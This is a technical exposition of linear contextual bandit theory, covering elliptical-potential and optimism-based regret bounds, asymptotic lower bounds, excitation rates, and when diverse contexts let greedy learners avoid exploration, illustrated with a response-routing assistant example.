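The proof, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) give it in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, follows the determinant of W. Let v = W_{t−1}^(−1/2)φ_t, so that ‖v‖² = s_t. Adding φ_tφ_t' to W_{t−1} multiplies the determinant by det(I + vv'). That matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + s_t and all others equal to 1, so

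det W_t = (1 + s_t) · det W_{t−1}.

Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms shows that ln(det W_n / det W₀) is the sum of ln(1 + s_t). The first inequality follows because min(1, s) ≤ 2 ln(1 + s) for every s ≥ 0. The second follows from two bounds. The geometric mean of the eigenvalues of W_n is at most their arithmetic mean, so det W_n ≤ (trace W_n / d)^d, and the trace is at most dλ + n because each round adds at most one to it.

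A round with s_t above 1 more than doubles the determinant, and this can happen only a limited number of times, however long the learner runs. Suppose it happens in k rounds, and build the matrix from those rounds alone. Its determinant is at least 2ᵏλᵈ, but the trace argument caps it at (λ + k/d)ᵈ. The left side grows exponentially in k and the right side only polynomially. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) turns this into the bound

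k ≤ (2d/ln 2) · ln(1 + 1/(λ ln 2)),

which for two features and λ = 0.01 allows at most 28 such rounds.

Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, prove a version of the lemma using eigenvalues. They replace W_{t−1} with W_t in the definition of s_t. Each of the d eigenvalues then has a ratio, its increase in round t divided by its new value, and s_t is at most the sum of these ratios. Over all rounds, an eigenvalue that grows from λ to μ contributes at most ln(μ/λ). The lemma therefore has a factor of d because each of the d directions contributes one logarithm.

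The logarithm cannot be removed. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2019) constructs a one-dimensional sequence for which the sum of √s_t is of order √(n ln n), which matches the upper bound. Li, Wang and Zhou note that this limits analyses that rely on the bound, but does not by itself prove that regret must contain the logarithm. The bound also depends on the starting matrix and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the lemma to capture this dependence when the starting matrix is close to zero.

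### Regret without a coverage assumption

The algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, OFUL, maintains the confidence ellipsoid for θ and looks for the action and the parameter in the ellipsoid that together give the highest reward. This amounts to choosing the action that maximises

θ̂'φ + √β · √(φ'W⁻¹φ),

where √β is the ellipsoid's radius and the second term is a bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true θ, as it does with probability at least 1 − δ. The optimistic value of the chosen action is then at least the true reward of the best action. So the loss in round t is at most the gap between the chosen action's optimistic value and its true reward. Both parameters behind that gap lie in the ellipsoid, hence

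loss in round t ≤ 2√β · √s_t.

The corresponding bound for a greedy learner contains the uncertainty about the difference between its choice and the best action. That uncertainty need not shrink if the learner never takes the best action. The bound for an optimistic learner contains only the uncertainty about the action it takes, and taking the action reduces that uncertainty.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no loss exceeds 2, and with β ≥ 1 the loss is at most 2√β · min(1, √s_t). By Cauchy–Schwarz and the lemma,

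regret ≤ √(n · sum of squared losses) ≤ √(8βdn · ln(1 + n/(dλ))).

Since β is of order d ln n, the regret is of order d√n up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a linear reward, bounded features, a bounded parameter and light-tailed noise, but no assumptions about the contexts. The set of available actions may change arbitrarily from round to round.

In the router question, with 100 ratings of A and one of B, a greedy assistant mistakenly estimates the warning's value θ₂ as negative about 31% of the time, and so prefers A to the best response, C. With √β = 2, an optimistic assistant adds a bonus of 2.01 to C and 0.2 to A. It then sends A only if its estimate of θ₂ is below −1.81, which happens about 1% of the time.

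An optimistic learner also stops exploring a direction when it no longer matters. An action that is worse than the best by Δ can be chosen only while 2√β·√(φ'W⁻¹φ) is at least Δ. Once its upper confidence bound falls below that of another action, the learner stops choosing it, and the uncertainty in any direction that only this action would reveal stays about the same.

The determinant can also be used to reduce computation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the algorithm can keep the same optimistic parameter until det W has grown by a factor of 1 + C, which multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √(1 + C). With C = 1, two features and λ = 1, the determinant can double at most 24 times in 10,000 rounds. In a two-dimensional simulation, a version that rarely changed the parameter had similar regret to the full algorithm and used about 350 times less computation.

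### What low regret requires

The d√n bound covers the worst problem a learner might face. On a fixed problem with finitely many actions, regret can grow as slowly as ln n, so we can ask more precisely how much any good learner must explore and in which directions.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) answer it in *The End of Optimism?* for a fixed, finite set of actions that spans the feature space, with standard Gaussian noise and a unique best action x*. They consider consistent policies, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n whatever θ is. This excludes a policy that does well on one problem by ignoring the others. Let G_n be the expected design matrix after n rounds, and let Δ be the amount by which the reward of x falls short of that of x*. Every consistent policy must satisfy, for every suboptimal action x,

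lim sup ln(n) · (x − x*)'G_n⁻¹(x − x*) ≤ Δ²/2 as n → ∞.

The quadratic form is the squared standard error of the estimated difference between the two rewards. In the long run, the gap Δ must be at least √(2 ln n) standard errors wide, which is about 4.3 standard errors at 10,000 rounds and 5.3 at a million. A Gaussian error of this size has a probability of roughly 1/n, so acting on such an error for n rounds adds only a bounded amount to the expected regret.

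#### The change-of-parameter argument

The proof compares how the same policy performs under the true parameter θ and under a nearby parameter θ', for which x is the best action and beats x* by a small amount ε. If the policy takes x* in at most half the rounds, it has high regret under θ, and if it takes x* more often, it has high regret under θ'. Low regret on both problems therefore requires data that distinguish them.

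The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can do so. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, each action y contributes half its squared change in reward, (y'(θ − θ'))²/2, times the expected number of rounds in which the policy takes it. The total is

KL = ½(θ − θ')'G_n(θ − θ').

Let E be the event that the policy takes x* in at most n/2 rounds. A standard inequality gives

P(E) + P'(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL),

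where P and P' are probabilities under θ and θ'. For small ε, the left side is at most 2(R + R')/(εn), where R and R' are the two regrets. Consistency makes R + R' smaller than any power of n, so the left side shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, and KL must be at least (1 − o(1)) ln n.

This has to hold for every θ' that makes x better than x*, including the one that is hardest to detect. Minimising KL subject to (x − x*)'(θ' − θ) = Δ + ε gives

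(Δ + ε)² / (2(x − x*)'G_n⁻¹(x − x*)).

Setting this to at least ln n and letting ε shrink to zero yields the condition. The minimising θ' changes with n, but consistency concerns a fixed problem, so Lattimore and Szepesvári choose θ' from a limit of the rescaled matrices G_n⁻¹.

If G_n stays singular forever, the policy only takes actions within some smaller subspace. Some available action x then has a non-zero component z perpendicular to that subspace. Let Δ_max be the largest gap under θ, and set θ' = θ + 2Δ_max z/‖z‖². Every action the policy takes has the same reward under θ' as under θ, so the policy behaves identically. But the reward of x is 2Δ_max higher under θ', so it exceeds the reward of every action the policy takes by at least Δ_max. The policy therefore loses at least Δ_max in every round under θ'.

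An assistant that always sends A has no regret if the warning is worth −0.5. If the warning is worth 0.5, C is better and the assistant loses 0.5 in every round, but the ratings it sees have the same distribution in both cases. A singular design matrix therefore implies linear regret on some problem, though not necessarily the one the learner faces.

### When a bad action is worth taking

The necessary condition implies a lower bound on the loss from exploration. Suppose the policy takes each suboptimal action x about k_x ln n times. Because it takes x* almost always, its uncertainty about the reward of x* becomes negligible, and the condition involves only the uncertainty about x. It requires x'H⁻¹x to be at most Δ²/2, where H is the sum of k_x xx' over all actions. Minimising the sum of k_x times the gap of x under this constraint gives the smallest constant that any consistent policy can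 have in front of ln n in its total loss.

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with three actions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, αε), with θ = (1, 0). If α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the third action is (0.99, 0.02), and the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.99.

The policy learns θ₁ precisely from (1, 0), so only θ₂ remains uncertain. Let D ln n be the information about θ₂, meaning the sum of the squared second features. Ruling out (0, 1) requires 1/D ≤ 1/2, so D must be at least 2. Ruling out (0.99, 0.02) requires 0.02²/D ≤ 0.01²/2, so D must be at least 8. Either suboptimal action could supply all of it:

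| | Using (0, 1) | Using (0.99, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per round | 1 | 0.01 |
| Information about θ₂ per round | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Rounds needed, divided by ln n | 8 | 20,000 |
| Regret, divided by ln n | 8 | 200 |

The bad action, (0, 1), incurs a hundred times as much regret per round but is 2,500 times as informative. The best constant is therefore 8, or 2α² in general. Without (0, 1), the constant is 25 times as large, at 200, or 2/ε in general, even though the learner would never choose that action for its reward.

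#### Why optimism misses the optimum

An optimistic algorithm takes (0, 1) only while that action might be the best. The action's estimated reward is near 0, and its bonus is about √(β/(D ln n)). The optimistic value of (1, 0) is at least 1 whenever the confidence set contains θ, so the algorithm stops taking (0, 1) once the bonus falls below 1.

A rough estimate of the regret uses β = 2 ln n, about the smallest radius that keeps the error probability near 1/n. The algorithm stops taking (0, 1) at D = 2, but it cannot rule out (0.99, 0.02) until D reaches 8, because that action's optimistic value stays above 1 until then. It collects the remaining 6 units by taking (0.99, 0.02), which adds 25 ln n to the regret per unit, so the total is about 2 + 150 = 152 times ln n. An algorithm that treats the actions as unrelated would have a constant of 202, so optimism gains fairly little from the linear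 structure here.

Thompson sampling has the same defect. It draws a parameter at random from an approximate posterior and takes the best action under that draw. After enough samples of (0, 1), hardly any draws give it a higher expected reward than (1, 0). Both methods choose an action based on its chance of being the best and give no weight to what its reward would reveal about the other actions.

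Lattimore and Szepesvári make the argument rigorous with a slightly different third action, (1 − ε, 8aε), where a ln n is the squared radius of the ellipsoid that contains the algorithm's confidence set. For small ε, the optimal constant is 128a², but any optimistic algorithm of this kind has regret at least of order (1/ε) ln n. The ratio of its regret to the optimal regret therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks. They also give a strategy that attains the optimal constant. After a short warm-up, it estimates the gaps, solves the allocation problem with those estimates and follows the solution, but it switches to a standard algorithm if later data contradict the estimates.

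#### The finite-time reply

The optimal constant can be a poor guide to regret over a finite number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, following the allocation would incur regret of about 8 ln n, or 55. Ruling out (0, 1) accounts for about 14 of this. The other 41 comes from learning that (1, 0) is better than (0.99, 0.02), yet choosing the worse of these two in all 1,000 rounds would incur regret of only 10. In this example, the extra exploration cannot reduce total regret until about 5,000 rounds.

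In *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) acknowledge that optimising for asymptotic regret "may make huge sacrifices in finite-time". They report that earlier asymptotically optimal algorithms had additional regret terms that dominated at every horizon of practical interest. Changing contexts also cause a problem, because the optimal constant does not depend on how often each context occurs. A context that appears once in a billion rounds can therefore change the constant as much as a common one.

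Their own algorithm acts greedily whenever the uncertainty about every available action is small relative to the estimated gaps. Otherwise it moves towards the estimated optimal allocation. They prove that it attains the asymptotic constant, and in simulations they report markedly lower regret than several baselines. For a learner with a limited number of rounds, though, the three-action example is more useful for showing what an optimistic learner ignores than for deciding how often to take bad actions.

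### How fast coverage grows

A learner may want to estimate θ itself, not just find the best action, for instance because it will later face different actions. The relevant quantity is then excitation, the growth of the design matrix's smallest eigenvalue λ_min. Statisticians and control theorists studied excitation well before bandit researchers did, because an engineer who estimates how a machine responds to its inputs also chooses those inputs based on earlier measurements.

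Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, gave the classic condition for such adaptively chosen data. With λ_max for the largest eigenvalue, least squares converges to the true parameter with probability one if

λ_min → ∞ and ln(λ_max)/λ_min → 0.

The squared error is then of order ln(λ_max)/λ_min. Hu and Ljung (2008) write in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm* that researchers in the 1970s generally believed λ_min → ∞ was enough, until Lai and Wei proved that ln(λ_max) must not grow faster than λ_min.

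The same rate follows from the confidence ellipsoid. Inside the ellipsoid, λ_min·‖θ̂ − θ‖² is at most β, and β grows like ln(det W), which is at most d ln(λ_max). Dividing by λ_min gives a squared error of order d ln(λ_max)/λ_min. The two rates match because Hu and Ljung's proof also bounds a sum of squared weighted norms by the logarithm of a determinant. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea behind their lemma to Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979.

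#### Persistent excitation

Control theorists often impose a stronger requirement, persistent excitation, under which λ_min grows at least in proportion to n. If the features are bounded, the squared error is of order ln(n)/n. Hu and Ljung use a weaker version, λ_min ≥ c·nᵞ for some positive c and γ, which gives a squared error of order ln(n)/nᵞ.

They also allow each measurement to contain an arbitrary disturbance δᵢ besides the noise, and under mild noise conditions they obtain a squared error of order

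(ln(λ_max) + δ₁² + … + δ_n²)/λ_min.

The estimate still converges if the summed squares of the disturbances grow more slowly than λ_min. In one of their simulations, the estimate converged despite a constant disturbance of 1 because the input kept growing, which made λ_min grow like n². In a bandit with features of length at most one, λ_min cannot exceed n/d. If the reward then departs from linearity by a fixed amount in every round, the disturbance term in the bound does not vanish as the number of samples grows.

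Choosing actions at random is a simple way to make λ_min grow linearly. If every coordinate of an action is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average outer product is the identity matrix, so λ_min is close to the number of rounds. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) uses such actions in a setting where rewards also depend on a hidden state that past actions influence. The learner acts randomly for H of T rounds, then commits to a sequence of actions based on its estimates. Exploration adds regret of about H, and an estimation error of order 1/√H adds about T/√H over the remaining rounds. These two terms are equal when H = T^(2/3), which gives total regret of order T^(2/3). Up to constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

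#### Finite action sets

With finitely many actions and a unique best one, a learner cannot combine linear excitation with low regret. Take a unit vector u perpendicular to x*. Only suboptimal actions add anything to u'G_n u, and each adds at most 1. A suboptimal action also costs at least the smallest gap Δ_min, so

λ_min(G_n) ≤ u'G_n u ≤ expected number of suboptimal rounds ≤ regret/Δ_min.

When regret is of order ln n, λ_min can therefore grow no faster than order ln n. Consistency requires it to grow at least that fast, so its growth rate is exactly logarithmic.

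This is at the edge of Lai and Wei's condition. λ_max grows like n, so ln(λ_max)/λ_min approaches neither zero nor infinity, and their theorem does not guarantee that the estimate of θ converges. Even a schedule fixed in advance learns slowly at this rate. In the three-action example, 8 ln n samples of (0, 1) give a standard error of about 0.1 for θ₂ after a million rounds. That is precise enough to identify the best of the three actions, but it could be far too imprecise for a different set of actions.

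#### Curved action sets

The situation changes when the actions form a smooth, curved surface. Suppose the learner can choose any point on the unit circle and θ = (1, 0). An action at angle a from θ loses 1 − cos a and adds sin²a to the information about θ₂. Since

sin²a = (1 − cos a)(1 + cos a) ≤ 2(1 − cos a),

the information is at most twice the regret, and for small angles it is almost exactly twice. Near the optimum, exploration costs very little per round and pays for itself at a fixed rate.

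Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) prove a converse in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets*: on such sets, a learner with low regret cannot avoid exploring. Let the action set be a surface f(x) = c whose matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is constant and positive definite near the best action. Spheres and ellipsoids qualify. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √n, then there are constants γ > 0 and n₀ such that

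λ_min(G_n) ≥ γ√n for all n ≥ n₀,

up to logarithmic factors.

Banerjee and colleagues again change the parameter, moving θ a distance η along the eigenvector of G_n with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. They show that this eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to the best action. The move therefore turns the best action by an angle of about η, and continuing with the old one would lose about η²/2 per round. With η = K/n^(1/4), the total loss would be about K²√n/2, which exceeds the allowed regret for large enough K. The algorithm must therefore behave differently on the two problems, which is possible only if the data it collects differ enough between them. The divergence between the data sets is ½η²λ_min, so λ_min must be at least a constant divided by η², which is of order √n.

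With finitely many separated actions, a small change in θ does not alter which action is best, whereas on a smooth surface every change in θ moves the optimum a little. In the finite case, a learner can therefore ignore the change without incurring regret, and each round that would reveal it adds regret of at least Δ_min.

A dense finite set of actions can behave like a curved one for many rounds. For example, a thousand actions spaced evenly around a circle are about 0.006 radians apart. By the same scaling, the learner starts to benefit from these gaps only when n^(−1/4) falls to about 0.006, which takes several hundred million rounds.

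| Growth of λ_min | Typical setting | Regret | Order of squared error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln n | Finite action set, efficient learner | ln n | No guarantee from Lai and Wei's condition |
| √n | Sphere or ellipsoid, efficient learner | √n | ln(n)/√n |
| n | Persistent excitation throughout | Linear if a fixed action set has a unique best action | ln(n)/n |

The √n guarantee weakens if the Hessian is positive definite but varies near the best action. Banerjee and colleagues then prove only that λ_min grows at least as fast as n raised to some power between 0 and ½, where the exponent depends on the shape of the surface. The theorem also concerns the expected design matrix, whereas an estimate from a single run depends on that run's own matrix. Extending the result to single runs requires a further stability condition. Their simulations suggest that single runs can also reach the √n rate: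 in 20 runs of Thompson sampling on spheres, ln(λ_min)/ln(n) rose above ½ and stayed there, even three standard deviations below the mean. The constants worsen with dimension. For OFUL on a sphere, γ shrinks like 1/d and n₀ grows like d².

These rates all apply when the learner faces the same actions in every round, so its best action covers only one direction. When contexts vary, the best actions in different contexts can point in different directions. Hao and colleagues prove that if these actions together span the feature space, even a standard optimistic algorithm has bounded regret.

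## Deciding whether varied contexts can replace exploration

A greedy learner never tries an action just to learn about it, which is attractive when exploration harms someone. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial, where exploring means knowingly giving one patient a treatment that looks worse so that later patients may benefit.

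A greedy learner can discard the best action after a little bad luck. Suppose one arm (an action in a bandit) gives a known reward of 0.5, and another gives 0.6 on average, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The learner tries the second arm once. With probability 0.46, the reward is below 0.5, and the learner never tries that arm again, so it cannot correct its estimate. It then loses 0.1 per round on average. Even if the first trial goes well, the arm's observed average may still fall below 0.5 later. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the learner abandons the better arm with a total probability of about 0.87.

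The context never changes in this example. When contexts vary, an arm that looks worse on average may still look best in some contexts, so a greedy learner keeps collecting data about it. Under diversity conditions, this happens often enough, and in enough directions, that deliberate exploration is unnecessary.

### Covariate diversity

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that observes one random context vector X per round. Each arm i has its own parameter vector βᵢ and an expected reward of X'βᵢ. With two arms, a greedy learner chooses arm 1 when X'(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive. The contexts that lead to arm 1 are therefore those on one side of a plane through the origin, and the current estimates β̂₁ and β̂₂ determine this half-space.

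Covariate diversity requires every half-space to contain varied contexts. There must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ XX' · 1{X'u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀,

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. However wrong the estimates are, each arm then receives contexts that span the space. Bastani and colleagues prove that after t rounds the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's design matrix is at least λ₀t/4, except with a probability that falls exponentially in t. This is persistent excitation, which the contexts provide for free, and it makes the estimation errors shrink like 1/√t.

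Errors of that size could still add up to regret of order √T over T rounds. To get logarithmic regret, Bastani and colleagues add a margin condition, which limits how often the two arms are nearly tied:

P( 0 < |X'(β₁ − β₂)| ≤ ε ) ≤ C₀ε for every ε > 0.

Suppose the error in the estimated difference between the arms is at most ε = c/√t. The learner can choose the wrong arm only if the true difference is at most ε, so a wrong choice loses at most ε. The true difference is this small with probability at most C₀ε. The expected loss in round t is therefore at most C₀ε² = C₀c²/t, and these bounds sum to order ln T over T rounds. Goldenshluger and Zeevi had already proved that no algorithm can do better than order ln T in this setting, so greedy learning has the best possible rate with two arms and these two conditions.

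#### Checking the condition

Let X be uniform over the four points (±1, ±1). The points form two opposite pairs. A half-plane whose boundary misses all four contains exactly one point from each pair, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each point has probability ¼, so the matrix is

¼ [ (1, 1)(1, 1)' + (1, −1)(1, −1)' ] = ½ I,

and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.5. If the boundary passes through a pair, the half-plane contains three points and the smallest eigenvalue is still 0.5. The condition therefore holds with λ₀ = 0.5. In this example greedy regret even stays bounded, because there is a smallest non-zero gap between the arms and the probability of an error large enough to reverse it falls exponentially in t.

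The condition fails if we replace the first feature with a constant 1, so that X is (1, 1) or (1, −1). For u = (−1, 0), X'u is −1 for both contexts, so neither lies in the half-plane and the matrix is zero. A regression uses a constant feature to give each arm its own baseline reward, or intercept. If the estimate of an arm's intercept is low enough, that arm looks worse in every context and the learner never tries it again, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.6. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the condition rules out intercepts. It also rules out any set of features that are never negative, such as the zeros and ones that record whether a response lists the steps or contains the warning.

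A distribution satisfies the condition if it gives similar probability to x and −x over a set of contexts that spans the space. Examples include a Gaussian centred at the origin and truncated to a ball, and a uniform distribution over any bounded region with the origin in its interior. But the condition's constant can be tiny. For the uniform distribution, Bastani and colleagues guarantee a value that contains the factor (R/x_max)ᵈ, where R is the radius of a ball around the origin that fits inside the region and x_max is the greatest length of a context. If R is half of x_max and there are 20 features, this factor is about one in a million, and the regret bound depends on the square of this factor.

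With more than two arms, the contexts in which a greedy learner picks a given arm fill an intersection of half-spaces, which may be empty even when every half-space is well covered. Bastani and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. If each arm that is ever best is clearly best on a varied set of contexts, a greedy learner that starts with a few random samples of every arm has logarithmic regret with some positive probability. Their lower bound on this probability is higher with less noise, fewer arms or more initial samples.

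### Small perturbations of the contexts

Kannan and colleagues object that covariate diversity is restrictive because it implies that every linear policy, including the best one, chooses each arm with at least some fixed positive probability, so no arm can be worse in all contexts. They instead use smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the problem and that choice is then randomly perturbed. Spielman and Teng introduced this approach to study the running time of algorithms such as the simplex method.

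In their model, each action has its own feature vector. An adversary that has seen all earlier rounds chooses these vectors, with length at most one, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ then shifts every coordinate. The learner sees the shifted vectors before it acts. It receives rewards only for the vectors it selects, so Kannan and colleagues need variety to survive the selection. If x = μ + e, where μ is the adversary's choice and e the perturbation, they require

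λ_min( E[ xx' | β̂'e ≥ b ] ) ≥ λ₀

for every estimate β̂, every μ and every threshold b up to a limit proportional to the length of β̂. Gaussian perturbations satisfy this because selection depends only on the component of e along β̂. The perpendicular components keep their full variance, and some variance remains along β̂ too.

If the actions share one parameter vector, each reward is informative about all of them, and greedy regret is at most of order √(dT)/τ² up to logarithms, with no initial data. If each of k actions has its own parameter vector, the learner needs a warm start, meaning some initial observations of every action. The number it needs does not depend on T, but Kannan and colleagues prove that with too few, greedy regret is linear in T with constant probability on some simple problems. The perturbations keep the selected contexts varied, but they can't make the learner return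 to an action whose estimate is far too low.

*Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sivakumar, Wu and Banerjee, 2020) sharpens both results. It shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the selected vectors' average outer product is at least of order τ²/ln k, even with an adaptive adversary. With a shared parameter, this lowers the regret after a short warm start to order √(dT)/τ. For 20 features, a million rounds and τ = 0.1, the earlier and new bounds are about 450,000 and 45,000, before constants and logarithms. If τ² is about 1/d, the new bound is of order d√T, matching that of optimistic algorithms. With separate parameters and the same τ, the required warm start falls from order kd⁶ to order kd³ observations, which for ten features is still about 1,000 per action before constants.

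Other researchers obtain logarithmic regret from anti-concentration, the property that a random quantity rarely falls in any given short interval. The margin condition is one example, since it limits the probability that the gap between two arms is close to zero. *Breaking the √T Barrier* (2022) assumes contexts with bounded, independent coordinates. One step of its proof shows that the true parameter and a second vector give the same best action among K, except with a probability that falls exponentially in d when K is fixed. More features therefore help at this step, although they increase the regret in the bounds above. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) cites Kim and Oh (2024) on logarithmic regret for greedy learners under a condition they call local anti-concentration.

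### Five conditions compared

*Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) translates five diversity conditions into one setting, where all actions share a parameter vector θ and contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Most of the conditions are named by the initials of the researchers who introduced similar ones. In the table, φ*(x) is the feature vector of the best action in context x, and each condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix shown to be positive.

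| Condition | Matrix | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundant | E[φ(x, a)φ(x, a)'], averaged over all actions a | Ensures that no feature dimension is superfluous |
| CMB | E[φ(x, a)φ(x, a)'] for every action a | Choosing between linear and simpler models |
| BBK | E[φ(x, a)φ(x, a)' · 1{φ(x, a)'u ≥ 0}] for every a and u | Logarithmic regret for greedy learning with two arms |
| HLS | E[φ*(x)φ*(x)'] | Bounded regret for LinUCB |
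| WYS | E[φ(x, a)φ(x, a)' · 1{a is best in x}] for every a | Bounded regret for LinUCB when each arm has its own parameter |

LinUCB, like OFUL, is an optimistic algorithm. BBK is the covariate diversity condition adapted to shared parameters. Papini and colleagues leave open whether BBK is enough for greedy learning with shared parameters, so the table entry refers to the original setting with separate parameters.

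WYS implies both CMB and HLS, BBK implies CMB, and both CMB and HLS imply non-redundancy. There are no other implications. An example with θ = (1, 1) and two equally likely contexts shows that HLS does not imply CMB. The first action has features (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in the other, while the second has (½, ½) in both. The first action is always best and its features span the plane, so HLS holds, but CMB fails because the second action's features never vary.

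CMB can also hold when HLS fails. Suppose there are two actions and two contexts. In the first context, the actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). In the second, they have (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each action's features span the plane across the two contexts, so CMB holds. But the best feature vector is (1, 1) in both contexts, so HLS fails. Each action's features can therefore vary widely while the best policy still gives data in only one direction.

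BBK's half-space requirement is demanding, but it does not need many distinct contexts. If each action's features run through the positive and negative unit vectors along every axis, 2d contexts are enough, because every half-space then contains at least one of the two vectors on each axis. Papini and colleagues, however, state that BBK requires at least 2ᵈ contexts when contexts are finite.

The first three conditions depend only on the features and on how often each context arrives, so someone with a sample of contexts can estimate the matrices before observing any rewards. HLS and WYS also depend on which action is best, and the learner does not yet know that.

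### Why spanning optimal features keep regret bounded

Hao and colleagues prove that optimistic learning has bounded regret under HLS. If the best actions in different contexts span the space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so the learner gains information about every direction just by choosing the best action in each context.

In the router question with θ = (1, 0.5), Response C, with features (1, 1), is best. Suppose half of the customers write through a channel that allows only short messages, so the assistant can send them A or B but not C. For those customers, Response A, with features (1, 0), is best. The optimal features are now (1, 1) and (1, 0), which span the plane, and the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product is about 0.19.

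The proof, in the form that Papini and colleagues give, assumes that every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least some gap Δ > 0. Let W and √β again be the regularised design matrix and the confidence ellipsoid's radius, and let L be the greatest length of a feature vector. When the ellipsoid contains θ, the earlier bound on an optimistic learner's loss gives

loss ≤ 2√β · √(φ'W⁻¹φ) ≤ 2L√β / √λ_min(W).

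Each loss is either zero or at least Δ, so every loss is zero once λ_min(W) exceeds 4L²β/Δ². This threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds because β does.

It remains to show that λ_min(W) grows faster. The usual regret bound for problems with a gap implies that the learner has taken suboptimal actions at most g(t) times by round t, where g(t) is of order (d ln t/Δ)². If it had always taken the best action, W would have grown by the average outer product of the optimal features in each round, apart from random fluctuations. Replacing an optimal action with a suboptimal one lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most L². Writing λ* for the smallest eigenvalue of the HLS matrix, we get

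λ_min(W) ≥ tλ* − (a term of order √(t ln t)) − L²g(t).

The first term grows linearly in t and the others grow more slowly, so λ_min(W) stays above the threshold from some fixed round onwards. From that round on, the learner makes no more mistakes as long as the ellipsoid contains θ.

The proof allows that round to come very late. For the two-channel example, with unit noise, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula in Papini and colleagues guarantees only that it comes by about round five billion. The constants are loose, and their simulations are more encouraging. In one, LinUCB had lower regret with a six-feature representation that satisfied HLS than with other exact representations of the same rewards that did not, including one with only two features.

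Papini and colleagues also relax the minimum-gap assumption, requiring only that contexts with a gap below ε have probability at most of order εᵅ, for some α above 2. LinUCB's regret bound is then of order n^(1/α) in general, up to logarithmic factors, but logarithmic if HLS holds.

#### Why spanning is necessary

Suppose the short channel closes and C is best for every customer. The ratings of C determine θ₁ + θ₂ but not θ₁ − θ₂. If θ changes from (1, 0.5) to just beyond (1.5, 0), with the sum still 1.5, C's ratings have the same distribution as before, but A is now better than C. A learner with low regret under both values of θ has to distinguish them, which requires ratings of A or B.

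The change-of-parameter argument behind the asymptotic lower bound gives the number of ratings the assistant needs. The rewards of A and B each differ by 0.5 between the two parameters, so each rating of A or B adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the divergence between them. The total must reach about ln n, which takes 8 ln n ratings. Each choice of A loses 0.5, which is less than the loss from B, so regret is at least about 4 ln n. While the short channel is open, the assistant gets these ratings of A at no loss.

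The same argument works whenever some available action has a component outside the span of the optimal features. Hao and colleagues note that regret can grow more slowly than ln n only if the optimal features span the same space as all available features. Papini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for LinUCB with finitely many contexts.

#### Spanning does not rescue a greedy learner

The proof relies on the learner making few mistakes early on, which greedy learning does not ensure. HLS holds for the assistant with both channels, but the features of the optimal actions only help if the assistant takes those actions. When it starts from the earlier log of 100 ratings of A and one of B, its estimate of θ₂ is negative in 31% of cases. It then sends A on both channels, receives no further information about θ₂, and loses 0.5 on every long-channel customer.

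### Starting greedy and checking the eigenvalue

Someone who suspects that contexts are diverse enough, but can't be sure, can monitor the data instead of assuming diversity in advance. Greedy-First, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, acts greedily for t₀ rounds and then checks in every round whether

the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's design matrix is at least λ₀t/4.

If any arm's matrix falls below the threshold, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard method with deliberate exploration. This always happens eventually if the learner stops choosing an arm, because that arm's matrix stops growing while the threshold keeps rising. The test uses only the contexts and the chosen arms, and it checks the same bound that covariate diversity guarantees with high probability.

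Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without covariate diversity, provided the margin condition and the exploring method's assumptions hold. While every arm passes the test, the estimates are accurate enough for the greedy regret bound to apply, whatever the source of the variety. If the algorithm switches to the exploring method, that method's bound applies from then on.

If there are two arms and covariate diversity does hold, the algorithm never explores with probability at least

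1 − (2d/C₁)·exp(−C₁t₀), where C₁ = λ₀/(40x_max²).

For contexts uniform over (±1, ±1), C₁ is 0.00625, so t₀ must be about 1,500 for a 95% guarantee. A shorter initial phase can trigger exploration just because the early data happened to vary too little.

In practice, λ₀ is unknown. Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first t₀ rounds by taking the smallest eigenvalue across all the arms' design matrices and dividing it by 2t₀. A poor choice can lead to unnecessary exploration but doesn't change the logarithmic rate.

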